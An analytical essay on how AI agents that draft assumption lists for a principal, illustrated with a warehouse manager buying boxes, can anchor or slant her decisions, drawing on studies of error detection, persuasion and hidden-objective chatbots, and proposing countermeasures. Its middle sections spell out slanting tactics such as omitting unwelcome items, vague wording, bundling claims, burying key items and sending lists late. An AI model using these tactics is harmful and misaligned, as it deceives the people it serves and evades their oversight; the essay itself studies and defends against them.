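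Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and left participants less confident in the plans. One participant found planning very challenging and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The manager should have less trouble with her list, because she knows her warehouse better than these participants knew the agent's rules for numbering steps. However, if she changes a correct assumption to a wrong one, the agent will act on her mistake, so researchers also need to count harmful edits.

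### Doctors and drafted messages

People may also miss errors in their own field. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) with 20 primary care doctors. Each doctor reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to fix 66.6% of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor fixed all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed the drafts were trustworthy, and 95% agreed they were helpful.

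The doctors caught about 33% of the planted errors. They had the training to recognise a dangerous reply, but they reviewed 14 drafts without planted errors, which gave them little reason to be suspicious. The experiment didn't include doctors who wrote their own replies, so it can't show how many mistakes doctors would have made without a draft.

Doctors seem to accept fewer drafts in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, including several pilots in working clinics. Doctors in these pilots used the drafts infrequently and nearly always edited them before sending. This is somewhat reassuring, but a doctor can edit a reply for length or tone and still miss a wrong dose.

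Human checking works much better on notes that software transcribes from dictation. According to *For the record*, a review of AI tools for clinical documentation, it reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. An odd word in a transcript often stands out, and the clinician who dictated the note knows what it should contain, whereas a false assumption about packaging reads as smoothly as a true one.

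### What the list leaves out

In a study by Choi and colleagues, four experts chose topics for labelling interviews. Two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, and the other two worked from the interviews alone. The pair with the list mostly merged or removed its topics, added few of their own, and ended with 12, while the unaided pair found 27. Each expert read a different interview, which may explain some of the difference.

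All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these, including civil society advocacy and policing and surveillance, were missing from GPT-4's list. Civil society advocacy covered 16.4% of the first set of interviews, so at least one of the missing topics was common. Policing and surveillance came up less often, but the experts strongly defended including it. They recovered the missing topics only because two people had worked without the draft. If the warehouse agent shows its list only to the manager, there will be nobody who has worked without the draft to notice what it left out.

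*For the record* explains that omissions are hard to spot in clinical notes because the reader has to recognise something that isn't there. The other four items on the manager's list may make an omission even harder to spot. They look like the result of a thorough search, so she may assume that the agent has already considered everything else.

Reviewers sometimes add material to a draft. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* counted the changes that 73 clinicians made to 200 drafted notes, and 556 of the 1,804 changes were insertions. Clinicians can check a note against a recent conversation with the patient, and standard headings tell them what kind of information belongs there. The manager has neither when she looks for an unstated assumption. The count also includes small wording changes and doesn't show how much the clinicians should have added but didn't.

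A detection rate that counts only the assumptions the agent listed can be misleading, because the agent may omit some of the wrong ones. Suppose the manager holds ten wrong assumptions over several seasons, and the agent lists seven of them. If she catches a third of those, she finds about 2.3. If she has a 10% chance of thinking of each of the other three, she finds another 0.3 on average. She then catches about 26% of all ten, although her detection rate for the listed ones is 33%.

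### A range of detection rates

The settings with known errors give very different detection rates:

| Setting | Share of errors that people caught or reported |
|---|---|
| Flawed plans that participants couldn't edit (He and colleagues) | 3–21% |
| Dangerous commands among routine permission prompts (Anthropic) | 13.6% |
| Contradicted survey answers (Aughinbaugh and Gardecki) | about 33% |
| AI-drafted replies to patients (PcMED Project) | about 33% |
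| Dictated clinical notes (*For the record*) | about 88% |

A reasonable estimate is that people catch about 10% to 35% of plausible errors they have no particular reason to expect. The dictated notes show that people can catch far more when errors stand out or when they know what the text should contain. The range is rough because the studies counted different things. In He and colleagues' experiment, for example, a participant could distrust a plan without knowing what was wrong with it.

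The selection rule earlier assumed a detection rate of 60%, which now looks optimistic for many items. At that rate, the short list of five assumptions saved $600 of an expected loss of $1,000. A rate of 33% would save about $330, and a rate of 10% only $100. Even $100 exceeds the $25 of the manager's time, so the list is still worth sending. But at the 10% rate, an agent that treats her confirmation as proof would ignore the remaining $900 of expected loss.

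Small items are also not worth listing when the detection rate is low. At a rate of 10%, each of the $200 items in the longer list would save only $2, less than the $5 cost of reading it, so the agent should leave such items out or check them another way.

None of these studies asked principals to confirm their own assumptions, so the range may not apply to the manager. She has more at stake than He and colleagues' participants, who earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, while a mistake could leave her warehouse full of useless boxes. Her list is also short. These differences should make her more likely to catch errors. If she measured the racks last week, she may well notice a wrong statement about them more than 35% of the time.

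Other differences could lower the detection rate. Survey respondents knew more about their own benefits than anyone else in the interview, yet many accepted a false statement about them. The manager may find an error in a demand forecast even harder to catch, because no past event can show that 30% is wrong. Newer agents will probably make fewer obvious mistakes than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, which makes the list more accurate, but the errors that remain may be mainly the most plausible ones. An agent should therefore use a separate detection rate for each kind of assumption and test it with the people who will answer.

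### When a draft makes the answers better

A draft can also remind people of things they would have forgotten. Survey organisations adopted dependent interviewing for this reason, and in both tax experiments returns were more accurate when the form was correctly pre-filled than when it was blank. The packaging item helped the manager in this way even though it was wrong.

The same argument applies to the annotation studies. An expert who must choose among 20 topics for every paragraph will probably overlook some. If GPT-4 suggests a topic that fits and the expert adds it, agreement rises because the labels have improved. Choi and colleagues infer from the higher agreement that the suggestions anchored and biased the experts. Their experiment supports the claim that the suggestions changed the labels, but without correct labels for comparison, they can't show how much of the change was bias.

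Schroeder and colleagues found slight evidence against careless copying. They mixed in easy questions on which people nearly always agree, and annotators who saw suggestions failed these about as often as those who didn't. The annotators with suggestions apparently still understood the basic task. But a manager can understand a sentence about packaging and still accept it when it's false, so this check rules out only the worst inattention.

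Whether a draft helps overall depends on how often it is right. Let g be the increase in correct answers when the draft is right, h the decrease when it is wrong, and e the share of drafted items that are wrong. The draft improves the answers on average if

(1 − e) × g > e × h

Suppose 70 out of 100 managers would name the correct box size without a draft, 90 would with a correct draft, and 40 would with a wrong one. A correct draft then raises the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points (g), and a wrong one lowers it by 30 (h). If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, drafts raise the share by an average of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 points. They lower it on average only if the agent is wrong more than 40% of the time.

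By this test, an accurate agent can be worth having even if people rarely notice its errors. But the average weights all errors equally. If the agent is right about delivery times and wrong about 130,000 boxes, the manager can be right more often and still lose money. Each item should therefore count in proportion to the loss an error in it could cause.

### Separating influence from improvement

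To measure g and h, researchers need to know the right answers and compare people who receive no draft, a correct draft, or a wrong one. The tax experiments meet all of these conditions, so they can show a benefit from correct pre-filling and a different effect from errors. Biro and colleagues' experiment has known errors but no doctors working without drafts. The annotation studies include people working without drafts, but the errors in their drafts are not known.

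*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* combines the two. Doctors diagnose simulated patients with or without an AI assistant, and the researchers record the doctors' accuracy and how often they submit a diagnosis that matches a wrong suggestion they have seen. The unaided doctors also provide a baseline for the second measure, because some doctors would make the same wrong diagnosis by themselves and the assistant causes only the additional cases.

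Researchers could separate the four effects by changing one feature of the list at a time. To measure anchoring, they could show some managers a forecast of 10% and others 50%, and tell everyone that a computer chose the number at random. The number should be random because a manager may have good reason to move towards an agent's figure if she thinks the agent has studied last year's orders. To measure acquiescence, they could give half of the managers a statement and the other half its opposite, then check whether the two groups' rates of agreement add up to more than 100%. To measure the effect of defaults, they could show everyone the same item but tick "confirm" in advance for only half.

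To test whether a list makes people overlook what it omits, the researchers would need a comparison group that has no list. They could remove the packaging item from a list, ask managers to add anything missing, and count how many mention packaging. They would then ask other managers at the same company to write their assumptions from scratch. If packaging came up more often in the second group, the incomplete list would have made the first group less likely to think of it.

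## What could an agent gain by slanting the assumptions it drafts?

If people catch only 10% to 35% of the plausible errors in a draft, most errors that happen to suit the agent's plan will get through too. Suppose the warehouse manager delegates purchasing again the following year, when she needs 100,000 boxes. Her usual supplier charges 28 cents a box and delivers in ten days. An express supplier delivers in two days for 35 cents, which is 25% more, and sells slower deliveries at prices in between. The manager wants to pay up to 10% extra for speed. A lower limit would rule out useful deliveries, and a higher one would waste money.

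The agent ranks the order with two-day service above the others. By slanting the assumptions, it can gain approval for that order, and its developer may earn a commission from the supplier. If the manager grants authority based on a slanted list, the company pays $35,000 for boxes that would have cost $28,000.

### Slanting a list without lying

If the agent wrote that the usual supplier had gone out of business, the principal could discover the lie with one phone call. The agent is less likely to be caught if it slants the assumptions using only statements that are true or at least defensible guesses.

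The agent can leave out an assumption that its principal would reject. Two-day delivery is worth its price only if the warehouse sometimes needs boxes at less than ten days' notice, and it doesn't, because the manager keeps two weeks' supply on the shelves. She would immediately reject "The warehouse needs boxes within two days of ordering", so the agent doesn't list it.

When an agent words an assumption loosely, the principal's confirmation means very little. The manager will readily confirm "Reliable delivery matters", and the agent then counts her answer as support for the express supplier, although a supplier that always takes exactly ten days is reliable too.

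The agent can also set a generous number. Suppose the manager's past orders are consistent with a limit anywhere from 5% to 25%. The agent could then write "The manager will accept prices up to 25% above the usual supplier's" without contradicting her records, but an agent with no favourite would have written something nearer 15%.

An agent can also bundle two claims into one assumption. "The shelves must not be empty in December, so fast delivery is worth paying for" begins with something the manager firmly believes. If the form allows only one answer per item, she can't confirm that belief without also agreeing that fast delivery is worth paying for.

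Finally, the agent can bury the item that matters. It puts the 25% limit eleventh of fifteen, between the pallet height and the invoice address, after the manager has confirmed ten harmless statements in a row. Anthropic's permission experiment gave some evidence that people grow less careful after a run like this.

The detection rate would not capture much of this slant because it covers only wrong items on the list. "Reliable delivery matters" is true, and the omitted item isn't on the list. A manager could catch every wrong item and still approve the express order.

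### The proposer's advantage

Economists met the same problem in votes on public spending. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a school board or public agency that alone has the right to propose a budget. Voters can accept or reject the proposal. If they reject it, a fallback applies, such as last year's budget or no budget at all. Each voter has an ideal level of spending and likes a budget less the further it lies above that level. The proposer knows what the voters want and wants to spend as much as possible, so it proposes the largest budget that a majority finds at least as good as the fallback.

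The proposer can get more when the fallback is worse. In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. If a new bridge is worth building at all, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of the old one. But voters with a dangerous bridge will approve a much larger replacement than voters with a merely ugly one. The model also implies that most voters may be better off if the school board can levy some tax without asking them, because rejecting its proposal then no longer means closing the schools.

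This was theory when they published it, and they were still developing a test using Oregon's school districts. Each district's fallback depended on how much it had spent in 1916, and they predicted that current spending would be higher where the fallback was low.

In the warehouse case, the manager is the only voter. She wants a price limit of 10%, and the further a limit is from 10%, the worse it is for her. If she refuses to delegate, she has to do the purchasing herself in her busiest month, which she finds as bad as a limit of 30%, or 20 points from what she wants. A limit of 25% is only 15 points away, so if she can only accept or refuse, she accepts it. The agent could have got 30%, but it has no reason to ask for more than the two-day service costs.

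A better fallback for the principal would weaken the agent's position. If she had a standing order with her usual supplier that continued whenever she refused the agent's draft, refusing might be only as bad for her as accepting a limit of 12%, and she would reject any higher limit.

Voters in the model can't amend a proposal, but the manager often can. Suppose that correcting the figure costs her the equivalent of 4 points, in time and trouble. She then gets the 10% she wants at a total cost of 4, so she corrects any limit above 14% and puts up with anything below it. The agent writes 14%, and she confirms it. In general, the highest limit the agent can get is

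10 + min(c, f), up to a maximum of 25

where c is the cost of correcting the item and f is the cost of refusing the task, both in points. The table keeps f at 20.

| Cost of correcting | Highest limit the agent can get | Most it can spend on 100,000 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She can't correct | 25% | $35,000 |
| 10 points | 20% | $33,600 |
| 4 points | 14% | $31,920 |
| 1 point | 11% | $31,080 |
| Nothing | 10% | $30,800 |

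Easy correction limits how far an agent can slant its assumptions, even when the manager can't realistically refuse. Once correcting is less burdensome for her than refusing, f drops out of the formula, and the agent no longer benefits from how badly she needs it.

Four percentage points of a $28,000 order come to $1,120. Correcting an assumption could cost that much if it made the agent restart its plan and miss a delivery date, but on the figures used earlier it would take about $25 of the manager's time, or less than a tenth of a point. On a $625 order, however, $25 is 4%, so the agent can slant its assumptions by a larger percentage on small purchases before they are worth correcting. An agent that places twenty small orders a day could overspend by a few percent on each without any one of them being worth an objection.

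In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law sets the fallback and the proposer can't change it, but an agent can make the manager's fallback worse by sending its list late. If the list arrives in September, she has time to make other arrangements, but if it arrives on 28 November, refusing it or starting again could leave her with empty shelves. An agent that was merely slow would gain the same advantage.

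The model also assumes that the manager knows her limit and notices the wrong figure. If she notices it only a third of the time and simply corrects it, the limit still averages 20%, because she accepts 25% the other two-thirds of the time. She is probably more likely to notice a large departure, which would restrain the agent a little. Suppose each point above 10% adds 4 percentage points to the chance that she notices. An agent that writes 25% keeps its 15 extra points 40% of the time, for an average gain of 6 points. If it writes 22.5%, it keeps 12.5 extra points half of the time, for an average gain of 6.25. With these invented numbers, the moderate exaggeration gains slightly more than the full one, and both do far better than an honest draft, which gains nothing.

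### How much an interested adviser can convey

The manager knows her own price limit better than the agent does, but the agent knows more about some other items. For example, it may have read shipping forecasts that she hasn't, and so have a good idea of how much extra is worth paying for speed this season. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser with private information who sends a message to a decision-maker with somewhat different interests. It shows that the message in effect conveys only a range containing the true value, and that the message can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

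To see why the agent can't convey an exact figure, suppose the best limit for the manager is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 40%, and the agent always wants a limit 5 points higher than the best one. If she believed whatever it wrote, it would write 17% when the best limit was 12%. Knowing this, she would subtract 5 from its figures. The agent would then add 10, she would subtract 10, and so on.

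The agent can still have reason to report a range truthfully. Suppose it has only two messages, "low" for anything under 10% and "high" for anything from 10% to 40%. Knowing only the range, the manager sets the limit at its middle, which is 5% or 25%. If the best limit is 9%, the agent wants 14%, which is closer to 5% than to 25%, so it truthfully reports "low". If the best limit is 11%, it wants 16%, which is closer to 25%, so it truthfully reports "high". At exactly 10%, it wants 15%, which is equally far from both limits, so it has no reason to prefer either message.

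*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, derives the boundaries for cases like this one, where the harm from a wrong decision grows with the square of the error. Each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the gap between what the two sides want. The table below applies this rule to limits from 0% to 40%. The last column is the manager's typical error (the square root of the average squared error).

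| How much higher a limit the agent wants | Ranges it can credibly report | Manager's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0–4%, 4–12%, 12–24%, 24–40% | 3.7 points |
| 5 points | 0–10%, 10–40% | 7.6 points |
| 10 points or more | None | 11.5 points |

An agent that wanted 15 points more than the manager did, as in the price example, could tell her nothing useful about the right limit, so she would do just as well to ignore the agent.

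The ranges get wider towards the top because the agent is biased towards high figures. If an agent is known to prefer expensive suppliers, a low figure from it is fairly good evidence, while a high one could fit a wide range of true values. Vagueness also hurts the agent, and in this version of the model both sides prefer the most precise set of ranges that their interests allow.

Some of an adviser's messages can be credible even when the adviser's interest is obvious. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who cares only about making a sale. A buyer learns nothing from "you should buy something", but can believe the seller about which product is better, since the seller earns the same from either. In the example, this information raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds and also benefits the buyer. The warehouse agent might likewise be reliable about which express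 service suits the manager but not about whether she needs express delivery at all.

All this assumes the manager knows how far the agent's aims differ from hers. If she thinks the agent is neutral, she believes its 17%, and it gets the full 5 points it wanted.

Omission needs a different model. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach, in which the adviser can make any claim, with one in which the adviser can withhold information but can't lie. In the second case, a sceptical reader has a good defence in treating silence as bad news. If an advert for a used car leaves out the mileage, a buyer can assume that it's high, because he knows that every car has a mileage. But the manager doesn't know that her list could have included an item about delivery times, so she has no reason to be suspicious when it's missing.

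### Slant without intent

An agent can produce a slanted list without meaning to mislead anyone. If it drafts by asking what must be true for each act in its plan to make sense, the list will depend on the plan it already has. If it starts from the express order, it writes "The manager will accept prices 25% above the usual supplier's". If it starts from an order with the usual supplier, it writes "The manager can wait ten days for delivery". Both lists answer the same question honestly, but only the second gives her a reason to mention that she can wait. In the first, the agent has recorded a requirement of its plan as something she believes. Drafting from a plan may well be the most common source of slant, because an agent can hardly find detailed assumptions without a detailed plan.

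Training could also cause slanting, because developers may reward a model when users approve of its work. If 90% of managers confirm "demand will rise by at most 30%", but only 60% confirm "demand will rise by at most 10%", a model rewarded for each confirmation will learn to write the first, although it gives the agent less to work with. It will also learn to leave out items that people tend to reject. The retail assistant described in *Thinking Is Not Telling* got the customer's confirmation without mentioning that it could cancel only the whole order. If its developer counted that as a success in training, the model would become more likely to omit such information again. Penalties for complaints and returned goods would counteract this, so the net effect depends on what else the training rewards.

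Language models can also shift meaning when nobody rewards them for it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models revise essays that people wrote in 2021. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models significantly changed what the essays meant. Their revisions shifted the meaning in a common direction, while human revisions of the same essays shifted it less and in more varied directions. If an agent's drafted assumptions err in a common direction, the errors will add up over a season's purchases, whereas random errors would tend to cancel out.

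Abdulhai and colleagues also had people write essays with a model's help. Among those who relied on it heavily, nearly 70% more essays stayed neutral on the assigned question. A model that drafts a manager's assumptions might similarly soften a strong opinion such as "never pay for express delivery" into "cost and speed both matter".

The Oxford Internet Institute's summary *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes a similar drift in social media posts. University of Oxford researchers asked models from several companies to improve people's posts on contested topics. The models changed which way the posts leaned even when told to keep the original meaning, and different models tended to push the same way, for example towards gun control and against the death penalty. If a manager checks one agent's list of assumptions against a list from another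 company's agent, the two may therefore agree because both agents slant their lists the same way.

A company that deploys a model can add a slant of its own, perhaps without realising it. The Oxford researchers recreated the X feature in which the chatbot Grok explains a post, and found that it supported posts against abortion more than posts for abortion rights. They removed X's instructions to Grok one at a time and traced the imbalance to a single line, which told it to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary" and didn't mention abortion. A purchasing agent's developer could do the same with an instruction like "make sure the customer never runs out of stock", which sounds harmless but favours the express supplier every time.

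Commercial interest is the least accidental of these sources, though the agent may have no information about it if its developer simply tuned it towards partners' products. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) states that the company's models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". It also ranks instructions from developers who build on the models above those from users, and lets developers override most of its guidelines. The manager is a user, so if she buys her purchasing agent from a firm that earns commissions, she depends on that firm's instructions as well as on OpenAI's intentions.

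Slant from any cause should show in the direction of the agent's errors. Suppose the manager writes down ten figures before she sees the draft, and the agent's figures differ from hers on all ten. If the agent is only making mistakes, about half of the differences should favour the express supplier. The chance of nine or more favouring it is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Nine out of ten would be good evidence of slant, but it wouldn't show the cause, because an agent that formed its plan too early would produce the same pattern as one with a secret commission.

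### Experiments with a hidden objective

The experiments closest to the express-supplier case are about shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, a fifth of them randomly marked as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the share of the books each participant named that were in fact sponsored, averaged across participants, with anyone who noticed no bias counted as zero.

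| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

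Random choice would have produced 20%. Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, so nearly all of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about them. All five models, including GPT-5.2, had similar effects. OpenAI had published its rule against steering users nearly a year earlier.

Salvi and colleagues then looked at how the chatbots steered people towards sponsored books. Outright false claims were rare, and only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. The chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book, but the amount of praise didn't predict what people chose. The best predictors were caveats and warnings about the other books, followed by flat, perfunctory descriptions of them, and then by tailoring the pitch to the participant. The researchers didn't control which techniques a chatbot used, so a participant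 who was already leaning towards a sponsored book may have led the chatbot to use more of them.

For the warehouse, this suggests that an agent would gain most by underselling the usual supplier, for example by writing "Ten-day delivery may be too slow in a busy December" or by leaving that supplier out. It also suggests that wording matters more than position. Position had a weak effect in the chatbot, but each batch of results had only five books, which participants could take in at a glance, so burying an item in a list of fifteen might still work.

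People who had followed the chatbot's advice seemed content with it. About a third of participants in every group kept their book when offered a dollar instead, with no significant differences between groups. When the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored, the share who kept their choice fell by about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction. A simpler explanation is that the sponsored books were chosen at random, so participants steered by the chatbot usually got a book about as good as any other. The manager, by contrast, would be $7,000 worse off. Still, an agent's developer shouldn't treat satisfied customers as proof that its lists are fair.

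Harmful advice also sways people, at least when the choices are imaginary. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people problems such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that exceeded the budget or probably didn't exist. Participants rated the options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model. It was neutral with some participants, but with others it secretly aimed for one of the harmful options, under a scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person there, 50 for another harmful option and nothing for the good one.

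In the financial problems, participants with the manipulative agent switched to a harmful option about 61% of the time. For the neutral agent, the paper's abstract gives a rate of 36%, but its results section gives 28%. In the emotional problems, the rates were 42% with the manipulative agent and 13% with the neutral one. Since participants made many harmful choices even with the neutral agent, only the difference between the groups reflects the hidden objective.

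A third group talked to an agent that had the same objective plus a list of established manipulation tactics, and it did no better than the agent given only the objective. Keeping such tactics out of a model's instructions is therefore unlikely to prevent slant, because the warehouse agent would need only a preference for the express supplier. Most participants also found the manipulative agent helpful (87% in the financial problems), and about 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. However, nobody in the study stood to lose money, and the agent had a description of each participant's personality, which a purchasing agent may not have.

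A draft can influence people without a conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. According to 500 independent judges, the assistant affected the opinions those people expressed in their posts. It also shifted their answers to a survey afterwards. The survey result is more worrying for a list of assumptions, because the manager may come to believe that fast delivery is worth 25% extra just from confirming it. Asking her again next week then wouldn't reveal the slant.

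*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible mechanism, in which people who write with an AI assistant shift from recalling their own ideas to evaluating the assistant's. But people can be swayed even after they have committed to an answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer in about 33% of the trials where the algorithm disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of those where it agreed.

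None of these experiments tested slanted assumption lists. The participants chose books, rated options or wrote posts, and nobody confirmed a statement about their own beliefs before an agent acted on it. The effect on the manager may be smaller, because she knows her business, has money at stake, and is reading a list of short statements, which gives the agent much less room for persuasion than a ten-turn conversation. But Salvi and colleagues' participants could at least see the books that the chatbot was talking down. A manager who reads "The manager will accept prices up to 25% above the usual supplier's" may never see the ten-day delivery that would have made her say no.

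## Which designs reduce anchoring and slanting?

The warehouse manager will probably read a list more carefully if she has to do more than agree with it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two exercises meant to make people think harder about an AI-written plan, one of which asked them to look for the plan's assumptions.

### A prompt to look for assumptions

The main experiment had 214 participants, who each worked through five writing tasks, such as reporting on customers' reviews of an app. For each task, they saw a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance, and rated how close these were to ready. One group then picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. A second group named the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group did neither. Everyone then rated the work again and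 wrote feedback on it.

Three of the five plans contained a planted error. In the app task, one step had the AI emphasise the positive reviews, although many reviews were complaints. The researchers counted participants as over-relying on the AI if they accepted faulty work in their feedback.

Over-reliance was lowest among participants who looked for assumptions and highest among those who answered the what-if questions. The effect size (Cramér's V) was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which for groups of this size means a gap of at most 19 percentage points. The published figures imply that the test treated each person's three answers as if they came from three people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. No other difference in over-reliance was significant. The experiment therefore supports looking for assumptions over asking what-if questions, but it doesn't establish that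 either is better than no prompt.

Participants who looked for assumptions also changed their rating of the work more often than the control group did (V = 0.12). This difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between individuals.

A statistical model in an appendix to the paper estimates accuracy at 33% with the assumptions prompt, 52% with no prompt and 58% with the what-if prompt, reversing the order in the main results. The model also estimates that tasks with planted errors were easier, although the raw figures show they were harder. The most likely explanation is that someone coded the outcome backwards, so the model predicts mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, the assumptions prompt may have helped more than the main results suggest. Until someone checks the data, the appendix is poor evidence for or against the assumptions prompt.

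Participants' overall mental load didn't differ significantly between the four groups, and people found the assumptions prompt alone less demanding than the assumptions and what-if prompts together (r = 0.12). They rated the combination as more helpful than the assumptions prompt alone (r = 0.17), although the combination didn't significantly reduce over-reliance. The paper's abstract reports that people found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the difference between those two ratings wasn't significant. Twelve other people tried both prompts in interviews. Six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the what-if prompt.

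These participants first judged the AI's work, then inferred what it had assumed, and then ticked a suggested answer or wrote their own. None of them was asked to confirm a candidate assumption. GPT-4o had also written the suggestions. For the faulty step in the app task, the choices were that highlighting positives matters most or that a balanced view is more persuasive. Comparing the two gave participants a good hint about the error. An agent with a reason to favour its plan might not offer choices that hint at its errors.

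The warehouse agent could use the same exercise. Before showing the manager its own list of assumptions, it could show her the step "order 130,000 boxes in October" and ask which assumptions the step depends on.

### Answering before seeing the draft

Another design has the manager answer two or three open questions before she sees the draft. If she has already written that demand will rise by 10%, the agent's 30% can't influence her initial estimate. The questions also give her no statement to agree with, and she may mention something the agent would have left out.

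In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but about a quarter of the time it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one. Some participants saw the suggestion and the reasons for it immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The table covers only the questions on which the AI was wrong.

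| Help from the AI | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Suggestion behind an obstacle | 27% | 48% |

The obstacles didn't reduce overall accuracy. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with an obstacle and 56% without one. The three obstacles didn't differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may come from any pause that lets people form their own view. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, the obstacles didn't significantly reduce the share of participants who followed the AI.

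In this experiment, participants who saw the AI's suggestion also saw a list of the ingredients it had recognised, which left out one that was visible in the photograph beside it. Nearly half of the people without the list found that ingredient, but very few of those with it did. The obstacles closed a little under half of that gap. So if the agent's list leaves out packaging, answering first will help the manager to think of it, but the manager may still miss it.

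*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the design on 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing them. When the AI flagged a finding, the group that saw the flags from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that diagnosed first. Most of this difference came from findings that needed no urgent care, which suggests that people are harder to sway on points they take seriously.

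Answering first didn't measurably slow the radiologists, and both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But both groups had to record a full diagnosis anyway, whereas the manager would otherwise only have to tick a box. If each open question takes her five minutes, three questions would use up 15 of the 27 minutes that a drafted list of five assumptions saved her in the earlier example.

After seeing the flags, the radiologists also revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate overall. The manager might likewise keep her own 10%, even if the agent has good evidence for 30%.

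Open questions may work best at the start. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 60 people a writing task and found that those who used a language model from the beginning had fewer original ideas than those who first thought alone. The agent should therefore ask a question such as "Is anything about packing different this year?" before it shows the manager its list of assumptions, while she is still searching her own memory.

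### Rival assumptions side by side

The agent could also ask the manager to choose between "The company will keep the present box until January" and "The company will change its box before January". The form would show the two in random order, tick neither, and let her answer that she doesn't know. Offering opposites deals with acquiescence because she can't agree with both, and survey designers often recommend it for that reason over asking whether people agree with a statement. Leaving both options unticked deals with the default effect.

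Offering several options works less well for numbers. If the form offers demand growth of 10%, 30% and 60%, the principal sees three anchors instead of one and may settle on the middle one. An agent could therefore steer her toward a price limit of 25% by offering 20%, 25% and 30%.

The agent can find better rival assumptions by drawing them from a different plan. "The manager will accept prices 25% above the usual supplier's" supports an express order, while "The manager can wait ten days for delivery at the usual price" supports an ordinary one. These aren't strict opposites, but by reading the second, the manager learns that she has a cheaper option, which a slanted list would leave out.

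Ghosh and colleagues' prompt paired a plausible assumption with a weaker one, but their experiment can't show whether the pairing helped, because nobody saw one assumption on its own. Reading and comparing two statements takes the principal perhaps an extra minute per item, and that time is wasted if the agent writes an alternative that nobody would choose.

### Evidence beside each guess

The agent could show the orders from the last three Decembers beside its demand forecast. Which she reads first probably matters. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 278 people saw a product's description, then customer reviews and an AI summary in either order. Some of the summaries and reviews were positive and others negative, so they sometimes conflicted. Participants rated the product at each stage, imagining they were buying it for a friend.

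In Wang and colleagues' study, the AI summary moved people's ratings more when they read it before the reviews. The reviews moved ratings about as much in either position, and only they could displace an opinion people had already formed. This favours showing the manager the records before the agent's guess. If she has already seen the guess, the records may still correct it. Asking her whether the draft influenced her would help little, because participants often underestimated how much the summaries had swayed them.

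The evidence also has to be relevant to the possible error. In the meal experiment, the AI gave reasons for each replacement, such as how much carbohydrate it would save and how similar it would taste. These reasons didn't help people notice that the AI had picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Similarly, the manager can't learn about a change of box from three years of December orders.

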